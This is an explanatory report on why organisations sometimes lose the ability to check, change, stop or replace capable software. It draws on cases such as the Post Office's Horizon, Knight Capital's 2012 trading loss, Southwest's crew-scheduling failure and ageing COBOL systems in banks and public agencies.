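# When superior software has eroded its owners' control and when it has not

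## What does it mean to lose control of software you own?

Organisations adopt software because it does a job faster, more cheaply or more accurately than they could otherwise. Many rely on it for decades and stay in control of it, while others find that they can no longer check, change, stop or replace it. Both groups include organisations with very capable software, so the software's quality alone cannot explain why some lose control.

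Control over software varies widely. The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) is a procurement notice extending a contract for Horizon, the system that records transactions in British post offices. The IT company Fujitsu has held the contract since 1999, and the Post Office extended it partly on the ground that it could not "simply hand this system over" to a different firm. A programmer who builds the Linux operating system has much more freedom. The build depends on a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run, and few programmers could explain in detail how theirs works. Yet they can replace the traditional compiler, GCC, with a rival called Clang by adding one setting to the build command. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Building Linux with Clang/LLVM*, this works on many types of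 processor, though not on all.

### Some terms

A specification describes what software is supposed to do and is kept separate from the code, the instructions that programmers write. Without a specification, the code is the only full account of the software's rules, so it is hard to tell whether an odd result is a mistake or what somebody once intended.

In this report, the owner is the organisation that runs the software or relies on it for its own work, whether or not it holds the code or the copyright. The supplier is the firm that builds or maintains the software. The Post Office is Horizon's owner in this sense, even though in 2021 it had to add to its contract a process for getting access to some of Fujitsu's intellectual property, so that it could modernise the system and eventually leave it.

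Leaving a system requires migration, which means moving the data and daily work to another system. The switching cost is everything the owner must spend or risk to do this. For Horizon, the Post Office listed disrupted service, trouble moving data, the expense of running two systems side by side, exit charges and the risk of losing know-how. An owner is locked in when such costs make leaving more expensive than staying, even though a better system exists.

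Lock-in comes in degrees, and owners sometimes have reasons to overstate it. The Post Office was justifying a contract extension without a competition, which procurement rules allow when changing contractor is impracticable. It had used the same sentence about handing the system over in a notice eight months earlier. It has since chosen the consultancy Accenture to take over Horizon's operation, and its *Horizon Replacement Programme* announcement describes a transfer of knowledge, working methods and "key people". So a handover was possible, given enough time and some of the people who already knew the system.

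Software is "superior" if it does a task faster, more cheaply or more accurately than the best alternative its owner could actually use. Even a mediocre program is superior if the best alternative is clerks working by hand. The label is open to dispute, because a program can be faster than the alternative without being more accurate. Horizon handled branch transactions on a scale that paper could not match, but its accuracy became the subject of years of litigation. A program may also be superior on most days and do harm on others.

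### Setting goals and reaching them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They wrote for a debate about AI, but the definition is general, and their examples range from thermostats to delivery drivers. They add that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion, since nobody controls the sunrise even though it happens reliably.

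By this definition, owners have control if they get what they want, whether or not they command every part of the software. A delivery company is in control if its parcels arrive, even though it does not steer the trucks.

Chin and colleagues also express the idea as a function. For a goal *g* and a system *s*, *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably bring it about, and no otherwise. An owner is in control of goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. An owner with one piece of software can therefore control some goals and not others. Control also need not depend on a particular system, provided another available system can reliably achieve the same goal. The Linux programmer has two compilers that will serve the same goal. By its own account, the Post Office in 2025 had no alternative to Horizon that met all its needs without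 a great deal of further development.

An owner needs four things to be in control. The first is the ability to set goals and to reset them when circumstances change. In 2022 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could do this only slowly. Staff could load new rates into the systems that ran its older benefits only at weekends, and only in sequence, because some benefits affect others. Loading them all took four months. Thérèse Coffey, then the minister in charge, and Peter Schofield, her most senior official, explained this to the Work and Pensions Committee in *The work of the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2022). The main state pension system dated from 1989 and held records for about 11.5 million people.

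The delay mattered that year because prices were rising fast. Most benefits rose by 3.1 per cent in April 2022, in line with inflation the previous September, while forecasters expected prices to be roughly 8 per cent higher than a year earlier. *IT constraints can shape policy design*, Tetlow's analysis for the Institute for Government think tank, contrasts the old systems with the one used for Universal Credit, a newer benefit whose rates can be changed very quickly.

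An owner must also be able to repeatedly find out what its software is doing, choose a response and carry it out. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, failed at all three on 1 August 2012. The US securities regulator, the SEC, gives the details in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had put new code on its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried the same flag that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost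 more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit and lagged when volumes were high. The firm had no procedures for guiding staff through an incident or for halting the router, which stayed connected to the market while technicians looked for the fault.

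Even a sound loop fails without enough capacity to meet the disturbances that arrive. Chin and colleagues take this requirement from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Southwest Airlines ran short of it in December 2022, when a winter storm proved worse than expected and the airline cancelled many flights at the last moment. The cancellations overwhelmed SkySolver, the program that assigns crews to flights. Southwest executive Andrew Watterson's account, reported in Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?*, was that the airline could not catch up once the program fell behind, because SkySolver had no record of changes that had already happened to crews' schedules and so could not reassign the crews properly. Other American airlines use the same program, presumably because it is very good at rearranging future schedules.

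Chin and colleagues count only what a system will do, which may differ from what it can do. A boiler's extra power is no help in a blizzard if somebody has set the boiler never to use it. Knight had a similar problem. It already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had connected no such shutdown to the router.

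The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues cite the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one file of ground software used imperial units where the trajectory models needed metric ones. They also cite two Amazon booksellers who each let a program set prices. The programs reacted to each other until a book was priced at more than $23 million. Neither program had to malfunction for this to happen, but no one was going to buy the book at that price.

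These requirements overlap, as Chin and colleagues concede. Southwest's trouble was a shortage of capacity, but its program also lacked accurate crew locations, which is a sensing problem. The scheme is better for explaining a single case than for classifying many.

### A working test

For comparing cases there is a further difficulty. Chin and colleagues deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to context, and with enough goodwill almost any owner could count as being in control. Something cruder is easier to apply to a historical record. The following test is this reference's own and not theirs:

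- Can the owner check what the software does, by some route that does not depend on the software or its supplier?
- Can the owner change what it does, soon enough for the change to be of use?
- Can the owner stop it, or override its output with a human decision, and carry on with the work?
- Can the owner replace it at a cost it could bear?

Each question covers a part of the definition that leaves evidence in documents. Checking is the sensing part of the loop. Changing covers both intervening and resetting goals. Stopping depends on a fallback, another way of doing the work that is ready to use, because an owner without one can't switch the software off without shutting down its own operations. Replacing means searching for a second system *s* that serves the same goal.

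The answers have to describe what happens in practice, because an organisation can have the formal right to make a decision but lack real authority, meaning effective power over the outcome. Knight, for example, had the formal right to disconnect its own router at any time in those 45 minutes.

The answers are also matters of degree, and they depend on the goal. Four months is tolerable for a benefit rate that changes once a year but far too long in an emergency. The test is also weak on the fit between goals. A bookseller with a repricing program could probably answer yes to all four questions and still list a book for $23 million, because the problem came from how two sellers' programs interacted, and neither seller was watching both.

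### What does not count as losing control

Not understanding a system is different from having lost control of it. Chin and colleagues point out that truck drivers did not design their brakes, but they can test them, use them and report a fault. Most users of compilers are in the same position. Access to the code does not guarantee control either. Knight developed and installed its router's new code itself, but its technicians still could not find the fault in time. Ignorance becomes dangerous when it removes one of the four abilities, such as when nobody left on the staff knows which line to change.

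An owner can also lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, which can make the loss hard to judge. In the British benefits case, the department could not quickly change benefit rates, but it could still get money to the people who received them. In May 2022 the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, defended the small rise in benefits by saying he was "constrained somewhat by the operation of the welfare system", a remark quoted in The Independent's *‘Computer says no’*. On 26 May the government announced a separate one-off payment. Schofield told MPs that his department had built a new delivery system for it and would make the first payments in early July, about six weeks after the announcement.

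Tetlow had already argued that a higher rate was possible within the financial year, with some delay, and that Sunak did not raise benefits further because he preferred other measures. One of those, a higher threshold for National Insurance contributions, also had to wait months while employers and payroll firms updated their software. The MP Nigel Mills similarly told Coffey that ministers could now make an extra payment to people on the old benefits, though two years earlier they had said they could not. Coffey replied that the earlier increase had served a different purpose, to help the newly unemployed. Whichever account is right, an owner's statement that its software made something impossible is weak evidence without support from what the owner managed to do when it wanted to.

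Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to somebody. A driver who steals a truckload of parcels is fully in control of the truck, but the company is not in control of its deliveries. The people subject to a system may be powerless over it while its owner does well, and the reverse can happen too. Claimants on the older benefits had no say over which computer held their records, although it affected how soon they could get a higher rate. During Knight's 45 minutes, other investors traded at prices that Knight's orders had moved, and some lost money while others profited. Harm to outsiders therefore doesn't prove that the owner has lost control.

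Lastly, owners can recover from a software failure. Chin and colleagues would say that Southwest lost some control in December 2022, but they add that control often returns once somebody fixes the underlying fault. Southwest appears to have fixed its fault. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), the airline spent over $1 billion on its operations after the storm, including $112.4 million on its network control centre, part of it for tools that help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, it rose from sixth to third among the ten largest US carriers for punctuality and from eighth to third for completed flights. The department believed that the spending had caused the improvement and waived an $11 million penalty instalment in return. An airline that can rebuild the tools that failed it has not permanently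 lost control of them, although nine months of rankings are only indirect evidence of how it would handle another great storm.

Owners can lose control in that lasting sense while their software still works. Horizon kept serving branches every day while the Post Office was unable to leave it. Knight is a clearer example. The SEC found, in a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, that the firm's risk controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, when the relevant rule began to apply. For more than a year, Knight traded roughly a tenth of all listed American shares without adequate means of catching a runaway order router, and it lost no money from that gap for nearly all of that time.

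## Why can a better system become harder to control?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave one of the earliest answers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine can escape its owner's control without being more intelligent than the owner, if it works faster than people can understand what it is doing. People can still criticise its work in theory, but the criticism may come long after it could help.

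An off switch is of little use to an owner who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but can't stand up because he cannot feel his body's position. In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is a long time, but the owner's information took even longer to reach him. The warning does not apply if human understanding keeps pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise, Wiener wrote, owners had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

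One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Samuel replied in *Science* the same year. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, apart from the odd malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put into it. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's late view of automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and judged the fears "largely unjustified".

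Wiener and Samuel can both be right. Samuel showed that the machine has no purposes of its own, but Wiener's argument never required it to have any. Knight Capital's order router, for example, did only what people had told it to do, but its instructions came from different people in different years, and nobody had considered them together. Samuel's later verdict is harder to dismiss, because most owners of computers had benefited from them by 1981. Something more specific than speed must therefore explain why some owners fall behind their software.

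### The people who understood it leave

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the main product of programming was the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents were secondary. He called this understanding a "theory" of the program. People who have it can explain how each part of the program matches something in the outside world, justify why the part is as it is, and respond sensibly to a request for change. To respond sensibly, they must notice that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that no set of rules could capture such resemblances, just as none captures the likeness between two faces.

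His main evidence was the history of a compiler. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and arranged for group A to supply full documentation, annotated code, written discussions of the design and personal advice. Despite having all these documents, group B several times proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the compiler already had facilities for such extensions and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted.

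Other programmers in group B's organisation then took over the compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that its original structure was still visible but that many unrelated additions had made that structure entirely ineffective.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur did not connect this with quality, but a program that runs untouched for years gives its owner more reason to move the programmers elsewhere than one that fails every week.

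The loss does not occur if newcomers work closely with people who already have the theory, as a music student works with a teacher. Naur thought a new team could never recover the theory from documents alone, and he advised such a team to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh. His evidence is too limited to support "never". It consists of the compiler and a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, which he knew about from his own experience or from people involved. But the compiler case shows that full documentation was not enough for a willing and competent team, and most owners have worse documentation. The Post Office's plan to move "key people" along with Horizon's operation fits Naur's view.

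### The program grows

Even an owner that keeps its programmers has to manage continual changes to its program. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM mainframe computers, using 21 sets of figures from successive releases. They proposed a law of continuing change, under which people keep altering a system in use until they judge it cheaper to freeze and rebuild it. They also proposed a law of increasing entropy, under which a system becomes more disordered over time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it".

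The first law leads to the second. A useful program gives its users ideas for further uses, while hardware and business conditions change around it. Programmers add features and repair faults, and each change disturbs the structure a little, so later changes involve more of the program. Belady and Lehman measured this effect as *C* = *M*ₕ / *M*, where *M* is the number of modules (separate pieces of code) in a release and *M*ₕ is the number that programmers had to handle to produce it. They admitted the measure was inadequate, but it was the best their records allowed.

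OS/360 also seemed to have a limit on how fast it could grow. All three releases that added more than about 400 modules went badly. One needed an unplanned clean-up release immediately afterwards. The other two were late and performed disappointingly, and after one of them OS/360 split into at least two separate systems.

Later evidence is stronger for growth than for disorder. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested the laws on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years. All nine kept changing and growing. Total complexity also rose in all nine, mainly because the programs were getting bigger. Links between modules increased as a share of possible links in only one program. Defects did not increase in any of the nine.

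This shows that programs can avoid decay over long periods, which is consistent with Belady and Lehman, who had said that work could hold disorder down. But Neamtiu and colleagues chose only actively maintained programs, and so left out the neglected ones in which decay is most likely.

A program can also go wrong even if nobody changes it. Lehman and Ramil argue in *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution* that every program used in the real world rests on assumptions about that world, and that more of them become false over time. Knight's old server, for example, was harmless only as long as no new order carried a certain flag. Lehman and Ramil wanted owners to record and regularly review these assumptions, which was not established practice even for safety-critical software.

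Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had already linked lost knowledge to growth in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that teams build large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have left by the time the systems are in use. Nobody then knows the rules behind the systems' decisions. Nobody dares to change the systems substantially either, in case they stop working, so they can only grow. Rosenberg and Weizenbaum concluded in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* that people have to trust what they can't comprehend. That conclusion is too strong where the owner has an independent check on the system, as truck drivers have on their brakes.

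### Nobody practises the old way of working

Owners often try to stay in charge by keeping someone on hand to watch the software and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this may not work. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic controls had taken over the routine work. Operators' manual skills fade without use. An operator who is out of practice makes a process swing back and forth around a new target level instead of bringing it there smoothly, as a practised operator does. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often.

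Operators who only watch also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who controlled plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get one. Operators who only watch must also take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

Watching a system is hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.

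A deeper problem is that the owner installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to make sure it does the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asked which decision the owner should accept when the operator and the computer disagree, if human judgement wasn't good enough for the task in the first place.

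The decline in operators' skill can stay hidden for a generation, because the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually those who once ran it by hand. Their successors never learn to do so. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

She also described remedies. Operators can control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A process that is cheap and simple to stop can shut down automatically, though this does not help with an aircraft in flight. The owner can also accept some loss of efficiency and have the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow. Bainbridge's short paper brings together other people's findings and does not measure how quickly skills fade, which later studies of pilots and doctors examined.

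### Checking stops being worth the effort

In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener attributed the danger of computers getting the upper hand to "essentially intellectual laziness". *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models how bosses can lose control to subordinates even when no one is lazy. Much of its reasoning also applies to owners and software.

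A boss has the formal right to choose a project, but a subordinate may know more about the options. The boss can study them too, and learns which is best with probability *E*, which rises with her effort. The subordinate learns with probability *e*. If the boss finds the best project, she chooses it. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because some projects are disastrous and choosing blindly would be worse. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the boss keeps the formal right to choose.

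A sensible boss studies less when her subordinate is more likely to know the answer. Let *B* be the value to her of the best project, α the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also good for her, and *e* the chance that the subordinate knows the answer. Each extra unit of her own study, *E*, is then worth *B*(1 − α*e*). If α is 0.9, extra study is worth 0.55*B* when the subordinate knows the answer half the time, but only 0.145*B*, about a quarter as much, when the subordinate knows it 95 per cent of the time.

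Software only partly fits the subordinate's role, because Aghion and Tirole were also interested in how being overruled discourages people from using their initiative, which doesn't apply to software. But the effect on checking requires only a well-informed adviser whose proposals usually suit the owner. The effect is weaker when checking takes little effort, or when the owner has reason to doubt that the proposals serve its goals. The danger is that the owner has to estimate α, the probability that a proposal suits it, from experience. If conditions change and the software's output no longer suits the owner, an owner that has sensibly stopped checking will be slow to find out.

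### Safeguards wear away while nothing goes wrong

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains her method, STAMP. An analyst draws an organisation and its technology as a set of controllers that keep a process within safe limits, and looks for ways the process could leave those limits. The method also covers cases like that of the two Amazon booksellers, in which no single component has to malfunction.

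In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson argued that organisations tend to drift towards greater risk. When a safeguard works, nothing bad happens, and managers under pressure to save money take this as evidence that they can cut back on it. Somebody then skips a test or leaves an alarm unread. If nothing goes wrong, the cut seems justified and the next one becomes easier. Eventually a problem occurs that the old safeguard would have stopped. Knight's omitted retest, for example, caused it no harm for seven years.

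Good software contributes to this drift by creating long periods without trouble. An owner can resist the drift by checking the safeguards as well as counting accidents, for instance by setting off an alarm on purpose to see who responds. Accident investigations have documented well that the drift can lead to disaster. How often it does is much less clear, because investigators rarely study organisations that trimmed their safeguards and came to no harm.

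### Leaving costs more than staying

An owner that notices its control slipping could still recover it by moving to another system, if one is available. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, shows how alternatives can disappear in a market with increasing returns, where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

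Buyers in Arthur's model arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, with some preferring A and others B. A buyer who prefers A gets *a* + *rn*ₐ from choosing A and *b* + *rn*ᵦ from choosing B, where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of earlier adopters and *r* is the benefit that each one adds. This buyer will still choose B once B's lead, *n*ᵦ − *n*ₐ, exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the preference for A is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 0.5, a lead of more than 20 is enough. From then on everybody buys B and its lead keeps growing. The random order of arrivals will eventually give one technology such a lead, and it may not be the one that would have served people better after equal development.

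Without increasing returns (*r* = 0), buyers follow their own preferences and both technologies survive. Economists also dispute how often the worse technology wins. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, rested on poor evidence that a rival was faster.

Buyers in Arthur's model choose once and never switch, so the model explains a shortage of rivals better than it explains why an owner keeps the same system. Switching costs matter more to that decision. An owner gradually fills its system with data, trains staff to use it and connects other programs to it. A good system attracts more of this investment than a poor one, and much of the investment is worthless in another system. A shared standard reduces the loss because it lets the owner take its work to a rival.

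An example with invented numbers shows how a sensible manager can put off replacing an old system. Suppose the old system costs 20 million a year more to run than a modern one. Replacing it costs 300 million, with a 20 per cent chance of a failure that costs 400 million more. The expected cost is 300 + 0.2 × 400 = 380 million, so the replacement takes 19 years to pay for itself, even ignoring interest. A manager who expects to stay in the job for five years would save only 100 million in that time, and so puts off the replacement.

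Suppose too that the cost of replacement rises 5 per cent each year, as the program grows and the people who know it retire. The expected cost is about 485 million after five years and about 619 million after ten, when the payback time is 31 years. If the owner will have to replace the system one day, the first manager's five-year wait has cost it 205 million, made up of 100 million in extra running costs and 105 million in a higher replacement price. But the next manager has a stronger reason to wait than the first did, because replacement now takes longer to pay for itself.

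The calculation so far does not include the value of control. If the old system also carries a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident costing 400 million, keeping it costs another 20 million a year on average. At the original price, the payback time falls to nine and a half years. That could persuade an owner that plans decades ahead, but it is still much longer than the period the manager plans for.

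Replacing the system in stages reduces the risk of a very large loss but does not by itself lower the expected cost. If the owner splits the job into ten equal parts, each costing 30 million with a 20 per cent chance of losing 40 million more, the expected total is still 380 million. The chance of the total reaching 700 million falls from one in five for a single project to about one in ten million for ten independent parts, although a weakness common to all the parts would make that outcome far more likely. If the owner learns enough from the first part to cut the risk of failure in the other nine to 5 per cent, the expected total falls to 326 million, which still takes more than 16 years to recover.

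The order of the stages matters more to the manager. If one part of the system accounts for 8 million of the 20 million yearly saving, replacing it first costs an expected 38 million and pays back in under five years, so even the impatient manager will do it. But if a temporary link between the old and new systems added 3 million to the cost, the payback would take more than five years. The other nine parts would still cost 342 million to replace, at the original risk, and would save 12 million a year. Replacing them would take at least 28 years to pay back, so the manager may well stop after the first part and leave the owner running two systems.

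An owner that stays for such reasons may eventually forget what it gave up. The political theorist Langdon Winner called this "reverse adaptation" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), meaning that people adjust their ends to suit their means. A company might drop a product because its billing system can't handle it, and a few years later no longer want to offer it. The company is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition, since it reaches the goals it now has. A record of its goals kept outside the software would reveal the change.

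Winner also suggested that people sometimes dismantle or disconnect a technology to learn how far they depend on it. An owner that switches its software off for a planned weekend tests its fallback while it can still switch the software back on.

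## Why do banks and public agencies run on code that few of their staff understand?

A core banking system is the software that records a bank's accounts, balances and transactions. During the day it accepts deposits, withdrawals and payments. At night it runs a batch, a series of programs that process the day's transactions in a fixed order, update the accounts and balance the books. Philip Teplitzky, who spent decades writing such programs for American banks, told the journalist Clive Thompson that the batch has to finish within six to eight hours. Thompson's Wealthsimple article, *The Code That Controls Your Money*, describes a Citibank centre that ran Teplitzky's code on 248 mainframes, the large computers banks use for this work.

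The order of the transactions affects what customers pay. Suppose an account holds £50, and a deposit of £100 and a withdrawal of £80 arrive on the same day. If the program handles the withdrawal first, the account is briefly £30 overdrawn and the customer may owe a fee. If it handles the deposit first, no fee is due.

Calculating interest involves similar choices. An account with £10,000 at 4 per cent a year earns 10,000 × 0.04 / 365, or about £1.096, each night. Ignoring interest on the interest, a program that rounds this to £1.10 every night pays £401.50 over the year, while one that rounds only at the end pays £400. Across a million such accounts, the difference is £1.5 million a year. A programmer had to choose a rounding rule, perhaps in the 1970s, and the code may be the only record of that choice.

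Much of this code is in COBOL, the Common Business-Oriented Language, which a committee drawn largely from the computer industry began designing in 1959. Programmers then often had to use cryptic languages that worked on only one manufacturer's machines. The committee wanted a language that would run on any computer and that a manager could read, so a COBOL program adds two numbers with the words ADD and GIVING. Companies could train beginners to use it in a few months. COBOL was also very fast at reading long files of records and updating each one, which is most of what a nightly batch job does.

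### How much COBOL is there?

In 2012, the Bank of New York Mellon reported having 112,500 COBOL programs with 343 million lines of code, one of the few first-hand figures available (IT World Canada, *Brain drain*, reprinted from Computerworld). Most were small modules for routine tasks, such as producing one report. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, reported roughly 60 million lines in 2014, in a document quoted in Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down* (2018). The total had hardly changed by March 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the agency's figure as more than 60 million.

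Industry-wide numbers are much less reliable. Increment cited figures that COBOL handles 95 per cent of cash-machine transactions and 80 per cent of in-person ones, but it attributed both to companies that make money from COBOL systems. Thompson repeated both percentages in 2020 without a source, and applied the first to card swipes instead of cash-machine transactions. Computerworld found that 64 per cent of respondents' organisations used COBOL, but it surveyed only 357 IT professionals, all of them its readers.

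### How the understanding went

Retirement is the most obvious cause. In June 2016 Robert Klopp, Social Security's chief information officer, said that most of the people who had built its systems 30 years earlier still worked there. But 37 per cent of the IT staff could retire within five years, according to Route Fifty's *Rewriting business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016). An extreme case was the system that tracked American veterans' benefits appeals. Its builder maintained it for three decades and planned to retire when it closed, he said in Logic's *Jed Wagner on Being the Sole Maintainer of the Veterans Appeals System* (2020).

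Knowledge of COBOL is easier to replace than knowledge of an organization's own programs. David Brown, who managed the Bank of New York Mellon's programs, found it fairly simple to retrain programmers from a newer language. He worried more about the bank's own rules, because newcomers could need a year or more to learn the programs. He wanted to hire them while the older staff were still there to teach them, as Naur would have advised, but the extra cost was hard to justify. "We haven't gotten to the point of feeling the pain yet," he said.

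Outsourcing moves knowledge out of the organisation sooner. Brown's bank used outside firms for maintenance but wanted to keep knowledge of the rules in-house. The British public sector has relied on outsiders much more heavily. The *State of digital government review* (2025), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), found that 55 per cent of the £26 billion spent on technology in 2023 went to contractors, consultants and firms that run services, and less than 20 per cent to permanent staff. Limits on headcount had made contractors easier to hire, although in central government they cost about three times as much per head as civil servants. The review also found that temporary staff made it harder to retain institutional knowledge. Mergers presumably have a similar effect, since the buyer inherits programs that its own staff did not write.

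Documents often can't supply the knowledge that staff lack. Bill Hinshaw, who began programming in the early 1960s, told Increment that programmers had to work out an organisation's business rules while they were learning how to write them in COBOL. Once the programs worked, fewer people needed to know the rules, so many companies no longer know exactly how their systems run.

Programmers disagree about how serious this is. In DW's *Fail by design* (2018), the technology consultant Simon Moores described old COBOL as "dark code" that few people can understand or repair. Jay Moseley, a retired bank programmer, replied that he could pick up a program somebody wrote 40 years ago and work out what it did, and mostly why.

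People who disagree about how well staff understand this code may be talking about different kinds of understanding. Naked Capitalism's *COBOL and Legacy Code as a Systemic Risk* (2016) quotes a bank insider who said it was fairly easy to see what a payments routine from the late 1960s did, but nobody knew what other parts of the system it affected or depended on. The story is anonymous, but the design of early COBOL makes it plausible, because any part of a program could change any of its variables. A programmer can therefore understand every line of a routine and still not know what will break if she changes it.

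That uncertainty makes people cautious. Adriana Stern, who worked for Canadian banks for 30 years, told Thompson that programmers usually added small patches instead of rewriting old code, because a rewrite might damage something that worked. David Garza, whose firm analyses old programs, said some systems were so tangled that their owners had banned changes. One client paid $1 million to have its rules reconstructed. Garza thought the job would have cost $200,000 if the original programmers had been there, but he was selling this service, so his estimate is only a rough guide. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) describes AI tools that can now do some of this work by explaining old code and drafting the missing manuals.

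Owners can recover lost understanding if they have a strong enough reason, as they did before the year 2000. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a program might read "01" as 1901 and pay 99 years of extra interest. A Canadian bank programmer whom Thompson calls Thomas spent two and a half years preparing for 2000. He said that he and his colleagues knew their systems so well partly because they had to go through every program.

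The bank still ran out of time, so it kept two-digit years in some programs and set a dividing line, with 87 meaning 1987 and 33 meaning 2033. That will work until about 2045. Thomas retired in 2007, and the bank still phones him when it needs changes.

### What the auditors found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked 24 agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scored the 69 systems on factors such as age, security and running costs, and picked the 11 in greatest need. These 11 were 23 to 60 years old. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses, and four ran on hardware or software that its makers no longer supported.

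A system's age was a poor guide to whether it was still supported. Six of the 11 systems were over 40 years old, and five of those still had supported hardware and software. Of the five younger systems, three did not, including the youngest. Eleven systems chosen because they were in trouble can't establish a general rule, but they show that an owner can keep a very old system supported and neglect a newer one.

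Only three of the 11 systems had a complete modernisation plan, with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Two had no plan. Agencies had already started work on seven of the systems without a complete plan. GAO asked Congress to consider making plans compulsory, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

DSIT estimated that 28 per cent of the systems in British central government were legacy systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. The government's definition covers systems that are out of support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective or too risky, so a system can qualify without being especially old. The estimate is rough because it comes from a survey in which organisations gave figures from 10 to 60 per cent, and about 15 per cent of respondents could not estimate their share.

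DSIT also gave reasons why the problem persists. Half of the respondents said that money set aside for fixing legacy systems often went to something else. The agency that licenses drivers and vehicles, for example, had to spend such money on carrying out new policy on electric vehicles. Legacy systems also often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. DSIT's example was the tax authority's contracts for its COBOL systems.

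Some owners do not have a full list of the systems they need to fix. *Public sector reform will stall without legacy IT overhaul* (Think Digital Partners, 2026) reports that DSIT found no comprehensive record of legacy systems even for central government, and that a think tank was still citing that gap in May 2026. Seven years after the US Social Security Administration started a programme to replace its core systems, *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (SSA OIG, 2024) found that the agency had no adequate process for identifying and tracking its legacy systems and no approved strategy for replacing them.

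The best recent evidence on banks is about outages. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee required nine banks and building societies to report their outages, which totalled at least 803 hours over about two years, according to the BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages*. Financial Institutions News' *Bank IT outages of over 800 hours in 2 years* (2025) reports at least 158 incidents, which the banks blamed on suppliers, changes to systems and software faults, among other causes.

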